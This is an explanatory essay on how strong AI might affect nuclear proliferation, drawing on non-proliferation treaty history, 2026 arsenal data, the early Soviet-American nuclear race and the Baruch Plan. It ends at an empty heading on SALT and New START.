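# Strong AI and the spread of nuclear weapons: would it speed or slow proliferation, and how would governments respond?

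## How states acquire nuclear weapons, and where AI could make a difference

Nuclear proliferation is the spread of nuclear weapons to states that did not have them. Nine states have them now: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which does not publicly acknowledge its arsenal. The number is small for a technology more than eighty years old because the bomb is hard to make, secret programmes tend to be discovered, nearly every country without the bomb has promised by treaty not to build one, and many governments have concluded that they are safer without it.

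Advances in artificial intelligence (AI) could weaken or strengthen each of these restraints. They could also affect the growth of the nine existing nuclear arsenals. How much AI matters depends on which parts of building nuclear weapons are hard and why governments try to build them.

### What a weapons programme needs

A nuclear weapons programme first needs fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. It must then turn that material into a deliverable weapon, a step called weaponisation, and it needs a way to deliver the weapon, usually an aircraft or a missile.

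The main obstacle is obtaining fissile material. Natural uranium will not work in a weapon without enrichment, which raises the share of the isotope that readily sustains a chain reaction. Enriching uranium on a useful scale takes an industrial plant. The power reactor at Bushehr in Iran runs on uranium enriched to 4.5%, while weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90%. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and a state must then separate it from the spent fuel, a step known as reprocessing.

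The same plants also reveal a weapons programme. Allison and Herzog point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) that enrichment and reprocessing either release detectable emissions or require large buildings that outsiders can see, whereas weaponisation can be done in small laboratories or at scattered sites. Monitors have therefore concentrated on the production of fissile material. If they miss it, they have little reason to expect a better chance of detecting the programme later.

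The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, puts Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% at about 440 kilograms (972 pounds). IAEA guidelines call for a monthly check on such material, but inspectors have not carried one out since Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, has said the stock could yield as many as ten bombs if Iran chose to weaponise it, but that this does not mean Iran has a bomb. The agency also does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors were due to visit on the day the bombing began.

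Know-how matters too, and some of it is tacit, meaning that people learn it by doing and find it hard to write down. Even states with decades of practice have trouble building new missiles. Russia's new Sarmat intercontinental missile is more than eight years late and has failed most of its test launches, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), and the American Sentinel missile is at least four years late and about 81% over its original cost. A first-time builder can settle for something much simpler than an intercontinental missile, but it would still have work to do to turn a correct design into a working weapon.

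### Why states want a bomb, and how they go about getting one

In a 1996 article that scholars still use as a starting point, the political scientist Scott Sagan set out three motives for building nuclear weapons. The first is security, when a government faces a nuclear-armed or much stronger enemy and sees no other way to deter it. The second is domestic politics, when the bomb serves the interests of people inside the state, such as scientists, military officers or politicians looking for votes. The third is status, which a country can gain as a great power by building the bomb, or as a respectable member of international society by giving it up.

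In real cases the motives overlap. Hardliners in Iran argued in the autumn of 2026 that only nuclear weapons would deter further attacks. This was a security argument, but they also used it to oppose their own government's policy. Outlook India, in *Iran Reaffirms NPT Commitment As Hardliners Push For Nuclear Bomb*, reported one member of parliament's view that if Iran changed course, it should build the bomb before leaving the non-proliferation treaty. Iran's security chief said on 31 October that the country had not decided to change its nuclear policy, and the official position on 9 November was that Iran remained bound by the treaty.

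Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, whose argument Allison and Herzog take up, hold that proliferation depends on both willingness and opportunity. Plenty of rich industrial states have the opportunity to build nuclear weapons but don't want them, while some poorer states have wanted them but lacked the opportunity. Each factor can also affect the other. Allison and Herzog suggest that once AI lowers the technical barriers, a government long put off by the difficulty of building a bomb may come to see it as feasible and so become more willing to pursue one.

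Extended deterrence, in which a nuclear-armed state promises to defend an ally with its own nuclear weapons if necessary, gives the ally less reason to build any. Doubts about that promise therefore raise the risk of proliferation, even among allies. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reports that several European states, including Germany, signalled in 2025 that they wanted arrangements with France and Britain to supplement their American ones. A French or British guarantee would not increase the number of nuclear-armed states, but a loss of faith in all such guarantees might.

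A state that wants a bomb, or wants to keep the option open, can pursue what Vipin Narang calls hedging, hiding or sprinting. A hedger builds up its technical base under the legal cover of a civilian programme and puts off the decision to weaponise. This gives it nuclear latency, the ability to build a weapon fairly quickly. A hider works in secret and hopes to present the world with a finished arsenal. A sprinter builds openly and as fast as it can, because it cares more about getting the bomb than about avoiding detection.

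States can switch between these strategies, often because of the chance of being caught. Allison and Herzog read Narang as saying that a hedger may start hiding if detection weakens, and a hider that fears exposure may start to sprint. Better detection can therefore help stop proliferation, but it could also lead a state that has already made a lot of progress in secret to speed up.

### The treaty, the inspectors and the logic of retaliation

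Under the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear-weapon states commit themselves in Article VI to pursue disarmament. The treaty has 191 parties and recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. To check that nobody diverts civilian material to weapons, the IAEA audits accounts of nuclear material, puts seals and cameras in plants and sends inspectors. These safeguards covered declared sites, and in 1991 it emerged that they had largely missed a big secret programme in Iraq. The agency then gained wider powers of access under the Additional Protocol, but only in states that consent to it. A party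 can lawfully leave the treaty by giving notice that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

States that already have the bomb are restrained from attacking each other by second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. If enough weapons would survive a first strike, striking first gains nothing. A counterforce attack tries to destroy the enemy's nuclear weapons before they can be used, so states hide their weapons in submarines, move them on trucks or bury them in silos. Because deterrence depends on how many weapons would survive, a small, well-hidden arsenal may deter better than a large one in known locations. China has traditionally stored its warheads apart from its missiles. Kristensen and Korda estimate that it may now have up to 34 warheads deployed with operational forces, and they read this change, together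 with an early-warning system under development, as an attempt to strengthen its second-strike capability.

### Arsenals and treaties in 2026

SIPRI estimated that the world had 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles for potential use, and the rest were retired and awaiting dismantlement. An estimated 4,012 were deployed with missiles and aircraft, and between 2,100 and 2,200 of those were on high alert. Nearly all the warheads on high alert belonged to Russia or the United States, which together hold around 83% of the usable warheads.

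The number of nuclear-armed states has held steady, but arsenals are growing again. The total number of warheads is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling old weapons. The usable stockpile rose by roughly 130 in a year, partly because SIPRI revised its estimate of Russian forces. China went from about 600 warheads to about 620 and is expanding faster than any other country, though even with 1,000 warheads in 2030 it would have only about a quarter as many as either Russia or the United States has today. North Korea may have assembled around 60, with fissile material for at least 30 more. In March 2026, President Emmanuel Macron said he had ordered an increase in France's arsenal and that his government would stop publishing its size.

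New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. Signed in 2010, it limited the warheads each side deployed on long-range missiles and heavy bombers and provided for reporting and verification, according to the defence think tank RUSI's *New START Expiry* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* puts the limit at 1,550 warheads a side. In September 2025, Russia offered to observe the main limits for another year, without verification. President Donald Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, but he apparently never replied before the deadline, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Outside analysts used to get official figures on deployed forces through the treaty, and now they must estimate them.

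Nothing has replaced it. Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and pledged a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. They set no date and announced no arms control talks (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). China has long refused three-way reductions, saying its arsenal is far smaller than those of the other two countries.

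The NPT remains in force but is in poor shape. Its parties review it every five years or so, and the conference that ended on 22 May 2026 was the third in a row to close without an agreed outcome. The immediate cause was a sentence in the draft saying that Iran can never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. According to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026), American delegates insisted on keeping the sentence, while Iran rejected it and wanted the text to condemn the attacks on its nuclear facilities. In 2022 the dispute was over a Ukrainian nuclear power plant under Russian occupation, and in 2015 it was over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

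These failures did not end the ban on new nuclear-armed states. Each conference broke down over a particular regional dispute, and the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, stressed afterwards that the legal obligations remain. But the bargain behind the ban is weakening gradually, as states that gave up the bomb in return for a promise of disarmament watch arsenals grow. According to Flatoff and Kimball, the five recognised nuclear powers also worked together to strip specific disarmament commitments from the 2026 draft. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that language on keeping human control over nuclear weapons, included in an early version, was gone by the final text. The next review conference is in 2031, and some forecasts expect AI to advance a great deal before then.

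### How close strong AI is

Strong AI, which many writers call artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people across nearly all such work. Progress towards both has been quick. Allison and Herzog noted in 2025 that large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots, had gone from performing at about undergraduate level on certain standardised tests in 2023 to showing competence in specialised science and engineering, though often in narrow areas and less reliably than a human researcher. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that by October 2026 AI agents that write software had taken on a crucial role in building AI, and that this is arguably the beginning of a loop in which each generation of AI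 speeds up work on the next.

Experts disagree widely about when strong AI will arrive and how suddenly it could increase a country's power. A 2023 survey of 2,778 experts gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. That survey is old for this field, and Rendall and colleagues report that the expected dates have since moved much closer. Many people now expect AGI within a decade, and a few maintain that it is already here. Some of this disagreement must come from different definitions of AGI, since people disagree about whether the same systems qualify. Sceptics argue that even brilliant ideas would still have to pass through procurement and production, which would hold back any sudden jump in a country's power.

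### Four ways AI could matter

AI could change a state's ability to build a bomb, hide its own programme or find another state's. It could also change how safe existing arsenals are and how much a government wants a bomb.

AI would make nuclear weapons easier to build, which pushes towards more proliferation. Allison and Herzog worry that language models could replace some of the skilled people a programme needs, and that developers will supply this ability unintentionally, because models that are good at mathematics, coding and science in general sell better. They cite Montgomery's opposing argument that states may struggle to absorb new technologies into nuclear programmes, because complexity, tacit knowledge and weak institutions have slowed them before. They reply that general-purpose AI is already widespread, so states will have people who know how to use it, much as Ukraine's hobby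 drone racers became the core of its military drone operations. The comparison is limited because a state can't buy highly enriched uranium commercially, as a hobbyist can buy a drone. As long as fissile material remains the main obstacle, advice from AI removes the smaller part of the difficulty. The nine existing nuclear states could use the same help to expand their arsenals.

AI could make secret nuclear programs easier to hide or easier to find. It already helps to sort satellite images, pick out suspicious purchases in trade records and distinguish earthquakes from nuclear tests. But it may also help a state to work with fewer and less conspicuous facilities. Allison and Herzog believe that detection is ahead of concealment today, but they fear that commercial technology improves steadily while detection improves in bursts, usually after a scandal. Politics also limits detection, because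 better software is of little use to inspectors if a government denies them access.

Some analysts fear that AI could threaten existing nuclear arsenals by locating submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by making an impenetrable missile defence possible. James Fearon, a political scientist, replies that countermeasures could defeat such methods and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Rendall and colleagues observe that the fear alone could make states quicker to use their weapons in a crisis, and could lead them to build more warheads so that enough survive an attack. These concerns mostly apply to states that already have the bomb, and the effect on newcomers is less obvious. A small first arsenal is the easiest kind to find and destroy, and if AI made that easier still, a state would have less reason to build one.

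Desire is the hardest of the four to measure. If one country seemed about to gain a decisive strategic advantage through AI, a lead large enough to impose its will on every rival, a weaker state might seek protection, most obviously from nuclear weapons. It might then begin a pre-emptive weapons programme, one begun because a rival is expected to gain a decisive capability first. AI could also reduce the desire for a bomb. Rendall and colleagues suggest it might ease conflict through economic growth, better monitoring of arms agreements and more credible promises between states, among other ways. But those benefits would mostly arrive with the technology, and the fear can come years earlier. Because a weapons programme takes time, a government that wanted this protection would have to act on a forecast, before anyone knew whether strong AI was three or thirty years away.

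## The first nuclear race, 1939 to 1949

Britain and the United States started work on nuclear weapons because they feared that Germany would build them first, but Germany made little effort to do so. By the time they had a weapon, their main rival was the Soviet Union. The United States then remained the only country with nuclear weapons for four years.

### A race against Germany

The Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered in December 1938 that uranium atoms split when neutrons strike them. Physicists abroad quickly saw that this might make a bomb possible, and several of the most worried were refugees from Hitler. One of them, the Hungarian Leo Szilard, drafted the letter that Albert Einstein signed in August 1939 to warn President Franklin Roosevelt. They cited as evidence a report that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized.

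The letter led to a committee but little money. A stronger push came from Britain, where two more refugees, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, calculated in March 1940 that a bomb would need far less enriched uranium than physicists had assumed. They admitted that they had no information about a German project, but argued that Germany might well be working on the same idea because the science was already public. They thought the only real answer to such a weapon was the threat to retaliate with one, so Britain should start at once, even if it never meant to use the bomb. In 1941 a British committee code-named MAUD concluded that a bomb was feasible, which helped persuade Washington to begin serious work. The historian David Holloway recounts in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* that Britain set its own work aside in 1943 and joined the American effort, the Manhattan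 Project, as a junior partner.

Germany started its uranium research in 1939 but decided in 1942 not to make a serious attempt at a bomb. Its army did not expect one in time to affect the war, and the small reactor project that remained never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. The Allies learned this only in late 1944, when Alsos, an intelligence mission that followed the advancing armies, captured German scientists' papers in Strasbourg. By then the Manhattan Project had spent about two years racing to beat Germany to a bomb that Germany was not seriously trying to build. After Germany's surrender, the British held ten German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house full of hidden microphones. When news of Hiroshima arrived, several of them refused to believe it.

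The discovery did not stop the work, because a programme that began as insurance against Germany had acquired other purposes. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, left the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos at the end of 1944 because the German threat had gone, but hardly anyone followed him. He later wrote that many colleagues stayed out of scientific curiosity, while others hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war against Japan. The government had also spent most of two billion dollars by then. Holloway judges that President Harry Truman used the bomb mainly to force Japan to surrender, and that his belief that it would help him deal with Stalin confirmed the decision.

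### Moscow after Hiroshima

Soviet spies had been reporting on the British and American work since 1941. In 1942 a young physicist, Georgy Flyorov, wrote to Stalin that Western journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, which he took as a sign of secret research. Even so, the Soviet effort stayed small. Avey, in *Tempting Fate* (2019), attributes this to the pressure of total war and the high cost of a project that seemed unlikely to succeed.

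The bombing of Hiroshima showed Stalin that an atomic bomb worked and that the United States had one, whereas Frisch and Peierls had had to guess what Germany could do. Two weeks later, on 20 August 1945, he set up a special committee under Lavrentiy Beria, the head of his secret police, and the Soviet bomb project became a crash programme. He told his scientists that the American bomb had broken the balance of power and that a Soviet one would remove "the great danger from us". He also saw the attack on Japan as a move against the Soviet Union, intended to deny it gains in the Far East and a fair say in the postwar settlement.

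Espionage helped the Soviet program, above all through Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos. Burr (2009) estimates that it saved the Soviets a year or two. According to Lobner, the first Soviet device may have been very similar to the Nagasaki bomb. *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb*, in Invention & Technology, recounts that seconds after the device exploded on 29 August 1949, Beria telephoned an observer who had watched American tests in 1946 and asked whether the explosion looked like an American one.

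The Soviet Union had stolen designs but still needed uranium. The United States and Britain had bought up the rich foreign ores, some more than half uranium, while Soviet ore often contained as little as 1 or 2%. Soviet engineers learned to use it with help from German specialists such as Nikolaus Riehl, whose team produced uranium metal at a plant near Moscow. The first Soviet test still came 20 months after the date the government had set in 1946.

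### How far the American estimates missed

The CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates was responsible for predicting the first Soviet test. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces its forecasts. In October 1946 the analysts expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. By December 1947 they thought one unlikely before 1953. The CIA director's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (Hillenkoetter, 1948) gave mid-1950 as the earliest remotely possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. The office repeated the mid-1953 estimate five days before the test. According to Burr, it did so again on 20 September, three weeks after the test and three days before Truman announced it.

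The central estimate was therefore off by almost four years, and policymakers who planned around it thought they had much longer than they did. The earliest date was off by less than a year, and the director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, cited this smaller error when he told Congress that he did not think the agency had been taken by surprise. A June 1947 report, based on worst-case assumptions about Soviet progress, had come even closer with a date of January 1950.

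Steury attributes most of the error to misjudging the Soviet uranium supply. The analysts relied on prewar geological surveys, which suggested that the Soviet Union had too little ore for a large programme, and they used the American project's timetable to predict the Soviet one. A source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of highly purified calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The United States produced 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure was used only in uranium production, and the quantity implied up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The analysts saw these figures but still relied on the surveys, concluding that Soviet reserves could not support so large a project. They also gave the subject little attention, and none of the about 80 estimates their office wrote between 1946 and 1949 was devoted to the Soviet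 bomb.

The system for detecting the test itself did work. On 3 September 1949 an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive debris on its filters. It was the system's 112th alert, and natural events had caused the previous 111. The network, which had been running routinely only since that spring, gave Washington near certainty about the test, but too late to prevent it.

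### What the monopoly bought

In 1949 Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that put the bomb under civilian control, complained that hardly anyone knew whether the United States had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. His speech appears in the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010). Official figures in the Department of Energy's *DOE Fact Stockpile 1993* (1993) show that the country had few bombs for most of the time it was the only nuclear power.

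| Year | Weapons in the American stockpile | Total yield (megatons) |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.53 |
| 1951 | 438 | 35.25 |
| 1952 | 841 | 49.95 |

Even these numbers overstate what the United States could have done in a sudden war. Until mid-1948 it had only about 30 to 35 bombers able to carry the weapons, all in one group in New Mexico, and they had to fly from foreign bases to reach Soviet targets. A crew of 39 took nearly two days to assemble one bomb. Avey relates that when General Curtis LeMay took over Strategic Air Command in late 1948, he ordered a simulated attack in which no crew hit its target.

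The Soviet Union had about 175 divisions, and American planners thought it could overrun continental Europe within about six months. They expected to retreat, bomb Soviet industry from the air and then fight their way back, much as in the Second World War. In May 1949 a military committee found that a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industry without defeating the country, and that it might strengthen the population's will to fight.

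The Berlin blockade of 1948–49 was the hardest test of the American nuclear monopoly, which failed to deter it. The Western powers were about to form a West German state, which Stalin saw as a serious threat, and in June 1948 Soviet forces cut the road, rail and river routes into the Western sectors of Berlin. Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain to signal resolve, but the aircraft could not carry atomic bombs, and Soviet intelligence probably knew it.

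Yet the Soviet Union held back in important ways. It did not shoot at the aircraft supplying the city or jam their radars, and its officials kept working with Western officials to manage the air routes. It also let a good deal of trade into West Berlin continue. In May 1949 it ended the blockade without having stopped the creation of a West German state. Avey attributes part of this restraint to fear that any war would turn nuclear. He admits there is little direct evidence that Soviet leaders considered the risk of an atomic strike when making decisions over Berlin, so his case rests on what they said about the bomb at other times and on how well their behaviour fits this explanation. There is good evidence that they feared the bomb. Stalin remarked after the 1949 test that if it had come a year or eighteen months later, the Americans might have "tested" their bomb on the Soviet Union.

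At the first postwar meeting of foreign ministers, in London in September 1945, American officials hoped the bomb would make the Soviets more pliable, but the Soviets took a harder line. According to Holloway, the bomb made Soviet leaders more careful about using force but less willing to compromise, because they did not want to look easy to intimidate. The American monopoly may have helped prevent a war in Europe, and it gave Washington the confidence to promise to defend its allies in the NATO treaty of April 1949. It did not get the Soviet Union to leave Eastern Europe or agree to international control of atomic energy.

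Historians disagree about how much changed when the American monopoly ended. Burr holds that the Soviet bomb emboldened Stalin to support North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950. Holloway thinks the communist victory in China mattered more, and the timing better supports his view. Nearly four weeks after the test, the Soviet leadership was still telling North Korea not to attack, and the Soviet Union did not have enough plutonium for a third bomb until the end of December.

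The American advantage in usable weapons was still growing. At the end of 1951 the United States had 438 bombs, while the Soviet Union had a handful it could deliver. But Truman did not seriously consider using the bomb in Korea, even after China entered the war. Good targets were few, allies objected, and attacks on Chinese cities would have widened the fighting.

### The preventive war that was not fought

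A small but prominent group argued that the United States should attack the Soviet Union, or threaten to, before the American monopoly ended. Quester sets out the case in *Nuclear Monopoly* (2000) that a one-sided war with crude atomic bombs might have spared the world a later war in which both sides had hydrogen bombs. In *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary*, a review of the book, Blackwell lists the advocates Quester discusses, including Winston Churchill, the mathematician John von Neumann, General Leslie Groves of the Manhattan Project, and Szilard, who had helped to start the project. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted to threaten the Soviet Union with war while it had no bomb, and Quester believes he would have carried out the threat. Russell's aim was a world government that would prevent any general nuclear war.

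The idea of striking first was more accepted inside the armed forces than official policy suggested. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes the report of a board that evaluated the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini. In 1947 the board recommended changing what the United States counted as aggression, so that the country could strike before an enemy's atomic attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff sent the report to the White House with the relevant paragraphs bracketed for Truman's attention, and did not argue against the recommendation.

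Those who argued for preventive war in public fared worse. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said in a speech that the United States should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". Soon afterwards General Orvil Anderson, head of the Air War College, lost his post after recommending in an interview that the United States attack the Soviet Union. Truman wrote in his memoirs that war prevents only peace.

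These speeches came a year after the Soviet test. Marc Trachtenberg's work on the American lead as a "wasting asset" explains why the debate outlived the monopoly. The United States was still far ahead, but officials knew its advantage would shrink as the Soviet arsenal grew, and some wanted to use it before that happened. Trachtenberg (1999), in *Making Grand Strategy*, reads NSC-68, a policy paper of April 1950 usually remembered as defensive, as a plan to build such overwhelming strength that the Soviet Union would have to pull back without a fight. The build-up took two years to change the military balance, and by then Truman was about to leave office. President Dwight Eisenhower wondered in a memorandum of September 1953 whether duty to future generations might one day require the United States to start a war at the best moment it could choose. By the end of 1954 his government had settled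 on a defensive strategy, and its policy papers rejected preventive war outright.

The political scientist Jack Levy argues that shifts in power are most likely to provoke a preventive attack when a rival is about to cross a major threshold, above all the nuclear one. The Soviet Union crossed that threshold in 1949, and the United States did not attack. Blackwell cites Quester's explanation that a liberal democracy could not begin a war of mass destruction in cold blood. Anderson's dismissal and Truman's distaste fit that view. But the United States had burned Japanese cities a few years earlier and had plans to bomb Soviet ones, so the inhibition was against striking first rather than against the weapon.

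Lack of means is probably enough to explain why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union before 1949. With 13 bombs, or even 50, it could not have defeated the Soviet Union, and it would probably have lost Western Europe in the attempt. Because officials mistakenly expected no Soviet bomb until 1953, they also saw no reason to fight in 1948. Neither point explains why the United States held back in 1951 and 1952, when its arsenal was large, the danger was plain and it was already at war in Korea. By then moral objections mattered more, as did the objections of allies whose countries would have been the battlefield.

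Quester himself doubts that a preventive war would have solved the problem for good. Bombing would not have destroyed what Soviet physicists knew, so the United States would have had to occupy the country or keep inspecting it by force. It would also have had to worry about every other state that might try to build a bomb later.

### What carries over to a race for strong AI

America's technical lead did not grow. Having a bomb does little to speed up the invention of the next one, and Soviet scientists took four years to match the fission bomb but three to match the full hydrogen bomb, which the United States demonstrated in November 1952. According to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*, CIA historians put the hydrogen bomb gap at nine months. They were counting a Soviet test of August 1953, which Holloway classes as an intermediate type rather than a full hydrogen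 bomb.

AI could be different because it can help build its own successors. If the loop Rendall and colleagues describe becomes strong enough, a lead of a few months might widen before the rival catches up. The lead should more closely resemble the nuclear one if progress depends mainly on chips, electricity and slow experiments.

The United States also took years to turn its nuclear lead into usable power. It had a working bomb in 1945 but no large arsenal until around 1950, by which time the Soviet Union had tested a bomb too. A handful of atomic bombs could only threaten destruction, which was of little use in bargaining over Germany. A state that reached strong AI first might face a similar delay, but in the meantime it could use the technology for research, intelligence and production without attacking anyone.

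Strong AI would probably be easier to copy than the bomb. Fuchs could pass on a design, but the Soviet Union still had to find the ore and build the plants. A spy who stole a trained AI model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, would have the finished product, and the thief's government would need only enough computers to run it. Theft might therefore close most of the gap with the leader, rather than a year or two of it. Computers are the closest equivalent to fissile material, and the uranium estimates suggest that counting a rival's chips could be a poor way to judge how far behind it is. The rival may have supplies that outsiders don't know about, or may learn to manage with worse chips, as Soviet engineers did with poor ore.

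American and British officials overestimated Germany's nuclear progress and underestimated the Soviet Union's. Governments can measure the AI systems that foreign companies release, which no one could do with a secret reactor in 1947. But they can't measure the systems that companies keep back, and a rival's strong AI would leave nothing like the radioactive debris from a bomb test for them to detect. A government that feared an unreleased foreign system would be relying on published science and the knowledge that its opponent was capable. Frisch and Peierls had roughly the same evidence in 1940, and it was enough to start a weapons programme.

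## Nuclear arms control from the Baruch Plan to New START, and how far it fits AI

In 1946 the United States offered to hand its nuclear monopoly to an international body, but the Soviet Union turned the offer down. Governments later accepted more limited controls. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was meant to stop more countries from getting the bomb, and from 1972 the two superpowers limited their own missiles and bombers. People who want international rules for AI have borrowed from all three efforts.

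### The Baruch Plan

The idea of international control is older than the bomb. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the Manhattan Project and open talks before an arms race began. Roosevelt was unpersuaded and left the meeting suspecting that Bohr might be a security risk. The idea gained acceptance after Hiroshima, and in January 1946 the UN set up an Atomic Energy Commission to work on it. A committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, a former head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, drafted an American proposal. Its consultants included J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the Los Alamos laboratory.

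The consultants doubted that inspection alone could work, so they proposed a UN Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines and refineries and carry out every nuclear activity with a military use (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*). States could still run power stations and do peaceful research. Inspectors could have recognised cheating more easily, because a country refining its own uranium would be breaking the agreement whatever the uranium was for. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that no single country would be left with them all if the scheme collapsed.

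The Acheson-Lilienthal report relied on openness and cooperation, rather than swift punishment, to keep countries in compliance, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, largely because Congress would accept him, but Baruch wanted tougher terms and refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report. His version threatened violators with "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", removed the Security Council veto in atomic matters, and returned mining and refining to private industry. On 14 June 1946 he told the UN commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005).

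Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered with a plan to ban nuclear weapons outright. Countries would destroy their bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect, each would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay.

The two sides argued most about the veto, though it mattered little. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others would be free to do whatever they thought necessary, including going to war, regardless of how the Security Council voted. But Baruch had told the American public that abolishing the veto was essential, which left him little room to give way.

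The order of the steps was a more serious problem. Baruch's plan began with a survey of Soviet uranium and other resources, while the United States would keep making bombs through most of the transition and give them up last. Wallace compared this to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards, its uranium and the state of its research, and had to show both before the Americans decided whether to keep playing. The survey could also have given American bombers a list of targets. Gromyko's plan reversed the order, so the United States would disarm before anyone had much assurance about Soviet nuclear work.

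Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy could have brought the two governments to an agreement. Any inspection thorough enough to satisfy Washington would have looked to Moscow like a threat to its survival. Stalin's own bomb project was already under way, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Many American officials thought they needed the bomb to defend Europe and expected to stay ahead for years. By mid-1946 both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda. In December ten members of the UN commission voted for the Baruch Plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

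The campaign group ControlAI, in *Cold War to Code War*, blames the Baruch Plan's failure on countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty, and says that giving it up for arms control is largely symbolic. For Stalin the loss would have been real, because he would have had to show a hostile power where his nuclear plants were while that power kept its bombs.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA

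President Eisenhower tried a different approach in his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, offering countries nuclear technology if they promised not to make weapons with it. The IAEA followed in 1957, during what Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, calls a tense phase of the Cold War. States would own the dangerous plants and international inspectors would visit them, a system Oppenheimer and his colleagues had thought too weak.

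In 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President John F. Kennedy warned that there might be 15 to 25 within a decade or so. Neither superpower wanted that, and they drafted much of the NPT together. The treaty added a promise of disarmament to Eisenhower's offer of civilian technology.

The IAEA's audits of nuclear material can expose a false declaration, but other governments decide how to respond. In 1992 the audits showed that North Korea had probably separated more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea still built a bomb, which it first tested in 2006.

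Ten countries have built nuclear weapons, and nine have them today, because South Africa dismantled its six as apartheid was ending. That is far fewer than Kennedy feared, but the gap does not measure what the treaty achieved, because he was describing a possibility while trying to win support for a test ban.

A *Foreign Affairs* essay of September 2026, which Minval published in Russian, gives the treaty only modest credit. South Korea and Taiwan dropped their programmes after the United States threatened to cut off military support and offered protection and market access if they complied. Sweden and Switzerland found the bomb too expensive. Argentina and Brazil gave up their ambitions after they became democracies and sought better relations with their neighbours. According to the essay, Israeli air strikes stopped the programmes in Iraq and Syria. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea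 got the bomb because they wanted it badly enough to withstand outside pressure.

Argentina and Brazil joined the NPT only in the 1990s, after they had changed course, so the treaty can't have changed their minds. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, so the treaty's good record among its members partly reflects who chose to join. But membership does make cheating harder. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, political scientists writing in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), argue that Iran had far more trouble hiding its nuclear work because it had already accepted inspections when that work began.

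Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* counts about two dozen countries that keep some nuclear latency, and observes that even countries of modest means could build a bomb if they were willing to pay for it. Most of the restraint must therefore be voluntary. The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably helped most with undecided governments, by giving them some assurance that their neighbours were holding back too. It did much less to influence governments that had already made up their minds.

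### From SALT to New START

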